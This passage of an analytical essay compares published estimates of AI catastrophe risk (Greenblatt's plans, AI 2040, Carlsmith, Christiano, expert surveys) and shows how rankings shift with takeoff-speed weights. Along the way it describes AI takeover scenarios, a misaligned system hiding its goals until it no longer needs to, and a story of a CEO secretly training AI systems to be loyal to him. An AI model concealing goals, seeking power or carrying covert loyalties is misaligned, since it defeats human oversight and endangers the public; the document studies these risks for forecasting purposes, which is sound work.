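The estimate for nuclear war is also incomplete. The authors cite a 2019 estimate by Rodriguez that the United States and Russia have a 0.38% chance of a nuclear exchange each year, and that an exchange has an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. Together these give about a 0.04% chance of a severe nuclear winter each year, or roughly 3% between 2023 and 2100 if the annual risk stays the same. The authors think AGI would increase this risk considerably, but they don't estimate by how much.

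Manheim's last objection was that the analysis ignored cyberattacks using AI that remains under human control. The authors accepted this and said they hadn't thought about it. Including such attacks would probably increase the share from other causes, at least for recoverable catastrophes. The authors added that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work. Manheim agreed but said that getting estimates from experts is harder than reviewing the literature.

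## Estimates that condition on lead time and political will

In some newer estimates, takeoff speed depends partly on policy, whereas Putera and his coauthors left it for forecasters to guess. The scenarios in these newer estimates describe how hard governments and AI companies try to make AI safe, and how much time the leading developer has for safety work before a rival catches up. A company with a six-month lead could pause for nearly six months and still be ahead, while a treaty that slowed its rivals too could give it years.

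A lead only helps if the developer is willing to give up some of it for safety. At a recent talk, Daniel Kokotajlo asked about 100 people how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was a three-month lead, of which the company would give up a third, or one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, but some 40% of the audience came from frontier AI companies.

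### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans that need progressively less political will.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years and a slow takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
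| D | A small team in a company that is mostly uninterested | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, which is about 11 times as high. Even if Plan A were ten times as likely as Plan E, Plan E would still contribute slightly more to the overall risk of takeover.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly try to advance Plans C and D rather than Plan A. Plans C and D depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Making Plan A safer can remove at most 7 percentage points of risk, and only in futures where governments adopt it.

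### The estimates in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* recommends a different priority, although Greenblatt is one of its six authors. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

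They also consider several alternatives, whose letters only roughly match Greenblatt's. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared them in a supplement. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, an AI-assisted article for a Japanese consultancy, reports these figures from it:

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of AI takeover | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
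| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Takeoff here means the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world. The takeoff lengths and takeover risks are Lifland's medians, assuming someone attempts the plan starting in early 2029. The probabilities in the last column are ranges across five of the authors.

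A forecaster who called any takeoff under two years fast would count C+, C and D as fast and A as slow. The probability of a fast takeoff would then depend largely on whether governments prevent one. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

It is easy to confuse the probability of a plan with its chance of success. In the first version of his article, Hamamoto described 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. He later corrected this, because 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if someone attempts Plan A. Multiplying it by the 3–15% chance of Plan A happening gives only about a 1–6% chance of both. (In an interview with 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the range was 5–20%, but that included plans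 similar to Plan A.)

### How much a few months would help

Lifland's Plan A includes a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 in Plan D, and about 200,000 times as much computing power for that work. He still gives Plan A a 28% risk of takeover. One possible reason is that an attempt at the plan can fail. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, thinks the biggest danger is going so slowly that the deal collapses. He points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

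Estimates of takeover risk are fairly close for Plan A, ranging from 19% to 30%, but vary much more for Plan C. Greenblatt puts the risk under Plan C at about 20%, Halstead at about a third, Lifland and Dean at about half, and Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70%. For Plan D, the estimates range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo).

Much of the disagreement is about what safety researchers could achieve in a few months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. They also couldn't rely on seeing their mistakes, because a misaligned system that understood its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needed to. He thinks even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking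 100 times as fast as a person, might solve the problem in a few years.

Greenblatt's 20% for Plan C is close to the lowest estimate that any author gives for Plan A. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions about competence, but they are consistent with his earlier advice. Someone who thinks a few well-used months would remove most of the avoidable risk has less reason to hold out for a treaty.

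### Combining the plans

The authors' ranges don't give a single set of scenario weights, but their midpoints can show how the calculation works. The midpoints add up to about 90%. The rest covers other futures, including Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, which the authors think might be better than Plan A if it could last. Leaving those futures out and scaling the midpoints up to 100% gives:

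| Plan | Scenario weight | Risk of AI takeover | Contribution | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 28% | 2.8% | 5% |
| B | 13% | 50% | 6.5% | 11% |
| C+ | 18% | 55% | 9.9% | 16% |
| C | 17% | 60% | 10.2% | 17% |
| D | 42% | 75% | 31.5% | 52% |
| Total | 100% | | 61% | 100% |

(The posterior weights add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 61% combines one author's risks with the midpoints of five authors' probabilities, so it may not be any team member's own estimate. It is not very sensitive to the weights. If Plan D had a weight of 25% or 50%, the lowest and highest figures any author gave, and the other plans kept their relative weights, the total would be 57% or 63%. Replacing Lifland's 75% risk for Plan D with Greenblatt's 45% or Kokotajlo's 90% changes the total more, to 48% or 67%.

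The total is the risk of a takeover, whether or not it leads to human extinction. Qubit reports that the team's estimates of the probability that misaligned AI causes human extinction range from 10% to 30%. If the takeover risk were 61%, these estimates would imply that between a sixth and a half of takeovers end in extinction.

The same table shows why Greenblatt's advice and the recommendation in *AI 2040* don't have to conflict. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total risk by about 5 points, and so would reducing the risk within Plan D from 75% to 64%. The better project depends on whether it is easier to persuade two governments to sign a treaty or to help a few company teams work under bad conditions.

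The first calculation may be too optimistic, because governments that chose Plan A would probably be more worried about AI, and perhaps more competent, than governments that allowed a race. If reluctant governments signed the same treaty, the risk might fall by less than 47 points.

The scenarios can also overlap, because one plan can turn into another. According to Hamamoto, the team suggested in August 2026 that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into an international agreement. That future would begin as Plan C+ and end as Plan A.

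### Adding a human seizure of power

All the risks so far come from misaligned AI, but a chief executive could also use AI to become dictator. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by Alex Kastner (2025), gives the team's guesses for the probability of this, conditional on avoiding an AI takeover. They range from 2% to 20%.

In the story, the head of the leading AI company has access to an unmonitored AI model that never refuses a request. He uses it to secretly train the company's other systems to be loyal to him, and they pass this loyalty on to their successors. The company then persuades the government to shut down rival American projects and give it their computing power. By the time the public notices how much influence he has, the president is a figurehead.

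Multiplying these guesses by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover gives the absolute risks below. The shares count only these two sources.

| | Risk of AI takeover | Dictator risk, using 2% | Share | Dictator risk, using 20% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan A | 7% | 1.9% | 21% | 18.6% | 73% |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | 28% | 1.4% | 5% | 14.4% | 34% |
| *AI 2040*, Plan D | 75% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5% | 6% |

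With Greenblatt's 7%, a dictator would be the larger of the two risks if the conditional probability were above about 7.5%, which is well within the team's range. With Lifland's 28%, the conditional probability would have to be above 39%. With the illustrative weights, the absolute risk from a dictator across all five plans in *AI 2040* is between 0.8% and 8%, or 1% to 11% of the combined risk.

These calculations use the same conditional probability for every plan, which is probably wrong. Kastner's story assumes that one company has a commanding lead. According to a note to the story, a government-coordinated slowdown would make this kind of coup less likely because officials would be watching the company. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* also treats the danger as greater when one project is far ahead of its competitors. Plan A in *AI 2040* would make almost all AI research public and let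 dozens of companies catch up.

If the chance of a dictator, given no AI takeover, is 20% in Plan D but only 2% in Plan A, then a dictator accounts for 6% of the combined risk in Plan D and 5% in Plan A, and the large difference between the plans nearly disappears. The share might be highest in Plan B, which merges the main American projects into one that the president ultimately controls. The team's 2–20% doesn't include seizures of power by presidents or small groups. If the chance that someone seizes power were 30% in Plan B, the absolute risk would be 15%, or 23% of the combined risk in that plan.

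Kastner points out that a chief executive who takes over with obedient AI looks the same from the outside as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. Even a historian might struggle to tell which catastrophe had happened. Almost everyone in Kastner's story is safe and prosperous, so it counts as a catastrophe only if the definition includes permanent disempowerment.

### Misuse by outsiders and structural risk

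Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence creates five big problems, from least to most worrying: misuse by weak actors, job losses, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control. The plan estimates give a separate probability only for an AI takeover, though the figure for chief executives covers part of the concentration of power problem. None of these numbers can be used to rank misuse by terrorists or a war between great powers.

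Kokotajlo thinks most misuse by weak actors is manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage. A slowdown could make this danger worse. In *AI 2040*, AI stays at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040 while companies in many countries offer it. If the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic were 1% a year, ten years of slow progress would carry a risk of about 10%, compared with 1% for a one-year takeoff. The longer period would also give governments time to build defences, but the published takeover risks don't include either effect.

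The takeover figures include some structural risk but don't report it separately. In Plan D, companies race because they expect to lose if they slow down. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, many of the resulting takeovers would have a structural cause, but the estimates count them all as misalignment. The estimates leave out other structural harms. Plan B could escalate from cyberattacks to war. Even in Plan A, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and Kokotajlo worries that governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need. The plan would pay every adult a dividend, which would replace their wages but not necessarily their political influence.

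Lifland's estimates of the chance of a great future give a rough idea of how large the missing risks could be. In Plan A, he gives a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The remaining 30% includes dictatorships and wars as well as futures that are merely disappointing. If all of those futures were catastrophes, sources other than AI takeover would account for 52% of the risk in Plan A. The same calculation for Plan D, where the chances are 25% and 10%, gives 17%. Either share could be higher, because a world could suffer a terrible pandemic, recover, and still have a great future.

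## Surveys and risk chains that leave takeoff implicit

Many widely quoted estimates of AI risk don't mention takeoff speed, though the forecaster must have assumed something about it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from AI researchers. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such a high risk in so short a time is hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff, unless Williams had in mind a catastrophe that doesn't need superintelligence, such as an engineered pandemic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a time limit, which is compatible with almost any takeoff speed.

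The sources of risk can be just as unclear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a figure of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among estimates of the probability of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. But the paper also notes that Amodei was talking about any civilisation-scale catastrophe, including those caused by failures of people, organisations and states.

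### The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which AI catastrophes they found most likely, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios".

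| Scenario | Risk source | Takeoff speed | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence": one AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment | Fast | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2: several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically | Misalignment | Not stated | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want | Misalignment | Not stated | 18% |
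| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | Structural risk or misuse | Not stated | 26% |
| Other scenarios | Any | Any | 25% |

The medians were lower, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". These add up to at most 82.5%, not 100%, so they can't be used as shares of the risk. The median answer for the three misalignment scenarios together was 50%, although their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5%.

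The 26% for war and misuse seems to be what was left after subtracting the other scenarios from 100%. The researchers reported that the mean for every named scenario was between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together would get at least 30%, and the total would exceed 100%. This may be because they asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean covers a slightly different group.

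The scenarios' averages were similar, but respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario received at least 70% from someone, but 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which summarises the full results, people tended to worry more about scenarios close to their own field. Policy researchers gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers to AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing.

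The "Superintelligence" scenario combines misalignment with a fast takeoff and a single dominant system. A respondent who expected one misaligned system to pull ahead slowly, as in Kokotajlo's story, had no obvious option except "other". Some of the descriptions under "other" were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so misalignment's average share could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%.

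The share of catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff is even less certain. It is at least 16%, the figure for "Superintelligence", and rises to about 67% if both parts of "What failure looks like" happen slowly but all the wars, misuse and other scenarios follow a fast takeoff. These posterior scenario weights correspond to ordinary weights of roughly 6% and 40% if a fast takeoff is three times as dangerous as a slow one.

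Some of the catastrophes might involve no takeoff. The survey's definition included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A commenter pointed out that this technically covers a nuclear war in 2050 that aligned AGI would have prevented, if anyone had built it. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions.

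Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and his co-authors noted that these respondents might have come to think other catastrophes were more likely to happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith reaches his 5% estimate by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how power over humans would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy.

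| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
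| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these six probabilities gives 5.1%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the total to over 10%, but left the six figures unchanged. Using low and high values for the premises had originally given results from about 1% to 40%. The 5.1% also accounts for a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If someone can, the original risk is 5.1% / 65%, or about 8%, which is fairer to compare with estimates that assume AGI.

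Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from one that departs from past trends, one that leaves a single group far ahead, and one driven by AI improving itself. He thinks serious risks can arise without any of these and doesn't assume them. One reader argued online that his risk estimate assumes a takeoff slow enough for people to deliberately deploy the dangerous systems. Carlsmith replied that he meant it to cover both fast and slow takeoffs, and both unipolar and multipolar ones.

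Takeoff speed affects the estimate mainly through premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false partly because he expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave and people catch them. A faster takeoff leaves less time to learn from them. On premise 5, he writes that a trillion dollars of damage need not grow into a complete loss of human power, "especially in slower take-off scenarios".

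The 40% for premise 5 is therefore an average over different takeoff speeds, and many combinations of probabilities could produce it. Suppose two forecasters have accepted the first four premises. One gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, and puts premise 5 at 80% after a fast takeoff and 30% after a slow one. The other gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance, and puts premise 5 at 60% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one. Both average to 40%. A reader who thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than Carlsmith did therefore can't tell how far to raise his figure.

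Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people and those caused by misaligned systems that don't seek power. Like the takeover figures in *AI 2040*, it includes some structural risk but doesn't report it separately. That risk is included because Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and others to feel pressure to follow.

### Christiano's breakdown

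Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates cover a wider range of outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents his probabilities that humanity will irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 48% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
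| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | 33% |
| Total | 46% | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The 22% consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't, but a smarter AI they build eventually does. Christiano puts the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. Counting only outcomes in which most humans die, takeover's share rises to 55% (11 of 20 percentage points). He warned that his numbers have about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 66% the next.

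The total includes both misuse and structural risk, but the two can't be separated. The 9% covers both terrorism and war. The last 15% includes "driving ourselves crazy", unwise commitments and permanent dystopias, and a dystopia could result from a dictator's actions or from competition.

Christiano gives no probability for a fast takeoff here. On the Bankless podcast, however, he said he imagined "something more like a year's transition" from AI systems that are a big deal to accelerating change, followed by further acceleration. Futurism's *AI Caramba* described this as a more gradual end than the one Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist, envisions. But if that year ended in superintelligence, it would count as a fast takeoff under the two-year cut-off in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

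When asked whether the 7% for later takeovers fell within the ten-year limit, Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability did. This suggests he gives little weight to takeovers that follow a takeoff lasting several decades, although he could still think such a takeoff is likely and safe.

He did estimate how much the risk depends on people's response. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that AI built by humans takes over at about 50%, instead of 15%. As in the estimates based on political will, the 15% is an average over futures with different amounts of effort, but he doesn't say how likely each amount is.

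### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys tend to ask about either the sources of risk or the speed of AI progress. The most detailed survey of sources is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing each other's reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

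| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These estimates give the risk from each source under two scenarios, which differ in how hard organisations and governments try to reduce the risks, not in takeoff speed. The experts' ratings don't cover how likely either scenario is, so readers have to weight the scenarios themselves.

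The figures can't be turned into shares either. Saeri and colleagues point out that the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the figures add up to well over 100%. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the group of raters differs from row to row.

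In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models' median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%. When the models chose the most likely main cause from four options, 88% of the answers named loss of control, 10% named competitive pressures, and almost none named malicious use.

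The 88% is the share of answers that named loss of control, not its share of the risk. Every answer would name loss of control even if each model estimated that it caused only 40% of catastrophes and the other three options caused 20% each. The prompt described this option as the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans", but included no question about how quickly such agents would appear. Kauk also warns that the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published expert surveys, so they add little independent evidence.

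Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing AI experts found various threat models, not how probable they thought them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading figures about whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and about risks and possible red lines, but such interviews don't give shares of risk by source. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* belongs to a series of surveys on both how fast AI will progress and how bad the consequences could be. AI Impacts explains in its methods *FAQ* that it asked half of its respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation, inequality and more powerful authoritarian rulers, but those answers don't divide the risk of extinction among its causes.

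Even a survey question about speed may not produce a scenario weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expects 23% of the expert panel to choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. An expert who was certain progress would not be rapid could still expect 23% of the panel to say it had been.

### Why shares don't reveal scenario weights

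Forecasters with very different views on takeoff can report almost the same shares. The invented two-scenario example gave a fast takeoff a 20% weight. Suppose another forecaster rules out a fast takeoff and puts the risk from misalignment at 5%, from misuse at 2% and from structural failure at 3%.

| | Two-scenario example | No fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario weight of a fast takeoff | 20% | 0% |
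| Share from misalignment | 51% | 50% |
| Share from misuse | 20% | 20% |
| Share from structural risk | 29% | 30% |
| Total risk | 15% | 10% |

The total risk differs, but readers couldn't infer the weights from it. If the second forecaster thought every danger was 1.5 times as large, their total would also be 15%, but their shares wouldn't change.

In fact, any set of absolute risks is compatible with any scenario weight. Let R be the absolute risk from one source and w the weight of a fast takeoff. If the forecaster thinks the source is equally dangerous at both speeds, its conditional risk is R in each scenario, and

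w × R + (1 − w) × R = R,

whatever w is. The same is true of every other source, so the reported risks don't rule out any weight from 0% to 100%.

The conditional risks don't have to be equal for this to work. The two-scenario example had absolute risks of 7.6%, 3.0% and 4.4%. A forecaster who gives a fast takeoff a 50% weight would report exactly the same figures with these conditional risks:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Absolute risk |
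|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 14% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Misuse | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Structural risk | 2% | 6.8% | 4.4% |

With two takeoff speeds and three sources of risk, a forecaster has to estimate seven probabilities: one for how likely the faster takeoff is, and six for the risk from each source at each speed. The overall risks from the three sources are too few to determine all seven. Each source's share of the total risk gives even less information, because any two shares determine the third.

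The missing information affects how people should respond to news. If both forecasters learned that takeoff would be slow, the one in the two-scenario example would rank structural risk first, at 5%, and misalignment last, at 2%, while the one who had already ruled out a fast takeoff would still rank misalignment first.

### What a survey would have to ask

A survey could tell these two forecasters apart with one more question, asking for the probability of a takeoff shorter than, say, a year, whether or not a catastrophe occurs. One would answer 20% and the other 0%.

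The survey would also have to ask for the risk from each source at each takeoff speed, so that the shares could be recalculated for different weights. The forecaster who rules out a fast takeoff would have to estimate the risk as if one had happened. That estimate can't be inferred from their reported 50%, since they might think that misalignment would almost certainly cause a catastrophe after a fast takeoff. Every respondent would also need to use the same definition of a catastrophe and the same rule for mixed causes.

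A survey that starts by assuming a catastrophe, like the one by Clarke and colleagues, could ask about source and speed separately. Respondents would divide 100% among six combinations, such as "misalignment after a fast takeoff" and "misuse after a slow one". They would then give the total risk of catastrophe and the ordinary weight of a fast takeoff. In the two-scenario example, 40% of catastrophes come from misalignment after a fast takeoff, the total risk is 15%, and the weight is 20%. The conditional risk from misalignment in a fast takeoff is then

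40% × 15% / 20% = 30%,

which is the figure that the forecaster started with.

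## How the ranking changes with scenario weights

When an estimate gives its scenario weights and conditional risks, a reader who disagrees with one of them can change it and recalculate the ranking. The simplest test is to vary only the weight of a fast takeoff and find the crossover weight, where two sources of risk change places. Ruth and Tom agreed on every conditional risk, so both would consider misalignment and misuse equally likely to cause a catastrophe at a weight of about 14%. Ruth's weight of 50% is far above the crossover, but Tom's is 10%, so he would agree with her ranking if he raised it by just over four points.

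### Finding the crossover weight

In the invented two-scenario example, the conditional risks in a fast takeoff were 30% for misalignment, 3% for misuse and 2% for structural risk. In a slow takeoff they were 2%, 3% and 5%. If w is the weight of a fast takeoff, the absolute risks are:

misalignment = 30% × w + 2% × (1 − w) = 2% + 28% × w

misuse = 3%

structural risk = 2% × w + 5% × (1 − w) = 5% − 3% × w

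all sources = 10% + 25% × w.

Misalignment and structural risk are equal when 2% + 28% × w = 5% − 3% × w, which gives a crossover weight of 3/31, or about 9.7%. Misalignment causes exactly half of all catastrophes when its risk equals half the total in the last line. That happens when 2% + 28% × w = 5% + 12.5% × w, which gives a weight of about 19%.

| Weight of a fast takeoff | Share from misalignment | Share from misuse | Share from structural risk |
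|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| 10% | 38.4% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| 20% | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| 80% | 81% | 10% | 9% |

The forecaster's weight of 20% is about double the first threshold, so misalignment's lead is fairly secure. But it is barely above the second, so a slightly lower weight would overturn the claim that misalignment causes most catastrophes. The other two crossovers, where misalignment overtakes misuse (3.6%) and misuse overtakes structural risk (67%), matter less here.

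With two scenarios, the weight on a fast takeoff at which two sources cross over is the gap between them in a slow takeoff divided by the sum of their gaps in both scenarios. For misalignment and structural risk, the gaps are 3 points in a slow takeoff and 28 in a fast one, which gives 3/31 again. This works only if the sources rank in opposite orders in the two scenarios, because no weight can change their order if one source is larger in both.

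The crossover weight also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If only existential catastrophes count, structural risk in this example is just 1 percentage point higher than misalignment risk in a slow takeoff (1.25% against 0.25%) and 17.5 points lower in a fast one. The two risks are then equal when fast takeoff has a weight of 1/18.5, or about 5%.

Published views on takeoff speed fall on both sides of these thresholds. If the invented conditional risks applied to the two-year cut-off in Müller and Bostrom's survey, structural risk would rank first at the technical respondents' median of 5%. The top two risks would be almost tied at the overall median of 10%, and misalignment would account for nearly half of all catastrophes at the overall mean of 19%.

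*Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) describes a more general version of this calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table of conditional probabilities, and a scenario tree is a simple example. The user states a requirement, such as one event being at least as probable as another, and the method finds the changes to the tables that would satisfy it. It works because the probability of any combination of events is a linear function of each number in the tables. In the takeoff example, each source's absolute risk is also a straight line when plotted against w, so the lines for any two sources cross at most once unless they are identical.

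### Changing a conditional risk

A reader might accept the 20% weight but doubt that misalignment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in a fast takeoff. Call that chance x. Slow takeoffs contribute 1.6 percentage points to the absolute risk from misalignment, and the absolute risk from structural failure is 4.4%. Misalignment therefore leads if

20% × x + 1.6% > 4.4%,

so x has to be above 14%. The forecaster could cut their estimate in half and still rank misalignment first. But misalignment would stop causing most catastrophes as soon as x fell below 29%.

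The next table combines the two tests. For each weight given to a fast takeoff, it shows the conditional risk that misalignment would need in that scenario.

| Weight of a fast takeoff | Misalignment leads if its risk is above | It causes most catastrophes if its risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 59% | Impossible |
| 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 20% | 14% | 29% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |

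Multiplying the first two columns gives roughly 3% in every row where misalignment can lead the ranking. A fast takeoff contributes its weight times its conditional risk, so halving the weight and doubling the risk leaves the contribution unchanged. An unlikely scenario can therefore decide the ranking. At a weight of 10%, with the original conditional risks, 100 of 1,000 futures are fast takeoffs, and these produce 30 of the 48 catastrophes from misalignment. The 900 slow takeoffs produce the other 18.

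If fast takeoff has a weight below about 3%, misalignment could not rank first in this example, even if it caused every fast-takeoff catastrophe that the other two sources didn't.

### Misaligned AI in the 2023 scenario tree

The scenario tree from the Open Philanthropy contest assumes a catastrophe and gives a 64% chance that AI is misaligned. Summing its leaves separately for each condition shows how much that figure depends on the scenario weights.

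| Condition | Share of catastrophes in the tree | Share of those with misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 42% | 72% |
| Slow takeoff | 58% | 58% |
| Unipolar | 50% | 62% |
| Multipolar | 50% | 66% |
| Intense competition | 60% | 69% |
| Mild competition | 40% | 57% |

The overall share with misaligned AI stays between 58% and 72% whatever weight a reader gives to a fast takeoff, so aligned AI never ranks first. Changing the weights on polarity or competition doesn't put it first either.

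Changing all three sets of weights together can't put aligned AI first either. The chance of misalignment is at least 50% on each of the tree's eight branches, and exactly 50% on only one, where competition is mild, takeoff is slow and the outcome is unipolar. Putting all the weight on that branch would only produce a tie. To put aligned AI first, a reader would have to lower the chances of misalignment themselves, for example by cutting all eight by more than about a fifth.

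The paper that presents the tree reports that lowering the chance of a fast takeoff under mild competition from 30% to 10% would not materially change its main conclusion. That change lowers the overall weight of a fast takeoff from 42% to 34%, but it lowers the share of catastrophes with misaligned AI only from 64% to 63%.

This stability says little about which risk source is largest, since loss of control causes only 35% of the tree's catastrophes.

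### Loss of control against other causes

The tree's estimates of existential risk, 5.7% from loss of control and 6.0% from other causes, are much easier to reverse. Any one of these changes would be enough, with everything else held fixed:

| Input | Published value | Value at which the two risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catastrophes caused by loss of control | 35% | About 36% |
| Unrecoverable share of loss-of-control catastrophes | 63% | 66% |
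| Unrecoverable share of other catastrophes | 36% | 34% |
| Weight of the leaf with intense competition, fast takeoff, several powerful systems and misaligned AI | 9.6% | About 12% |

The last row comes from applying the two-scenario method to that leaf and the rest of the tree. Within the leaf, unrecoverable catastrophes due to loss of control make up 56% of all catastrophes and those due to other causes make up 16.5%, so loss of control leads by 39.5 points. Across the rest of the tree, it trails by about 5.5 points. The leaf's crossover weight is therefore 5.5 / (5.5 + 39.5), or about 12%.

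A modest change in the weight of a fast takeoff could have the same effect. Suppose loss of control's margin over other causes of existential catastrophe is 20 points higher after a fast takeoff than after a slow one. Raising the tree's weight for a fast takeoff from 42% to 48% would then close the gap. If the difference were only 10 points, the weight would have to rise to about 54%.

Chan and Darwiche (2011) show in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* that small changes in a network's probabilities can sometimes alter its results greatly, contrary to the common view that they hardly matter. By contrast, none of the changes in the table moves either existential risk very far. They reverse the order only because the two risks were nearly tied to begin with.

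The authors concluded that the two risks were comparable, which is a much safer claim than saying that other causes rank first. Other causes would fall to a third of the existential risk only if the share of catastrophes caused by loss of control rose from 35% to about 53%.

### What else changes with the weight

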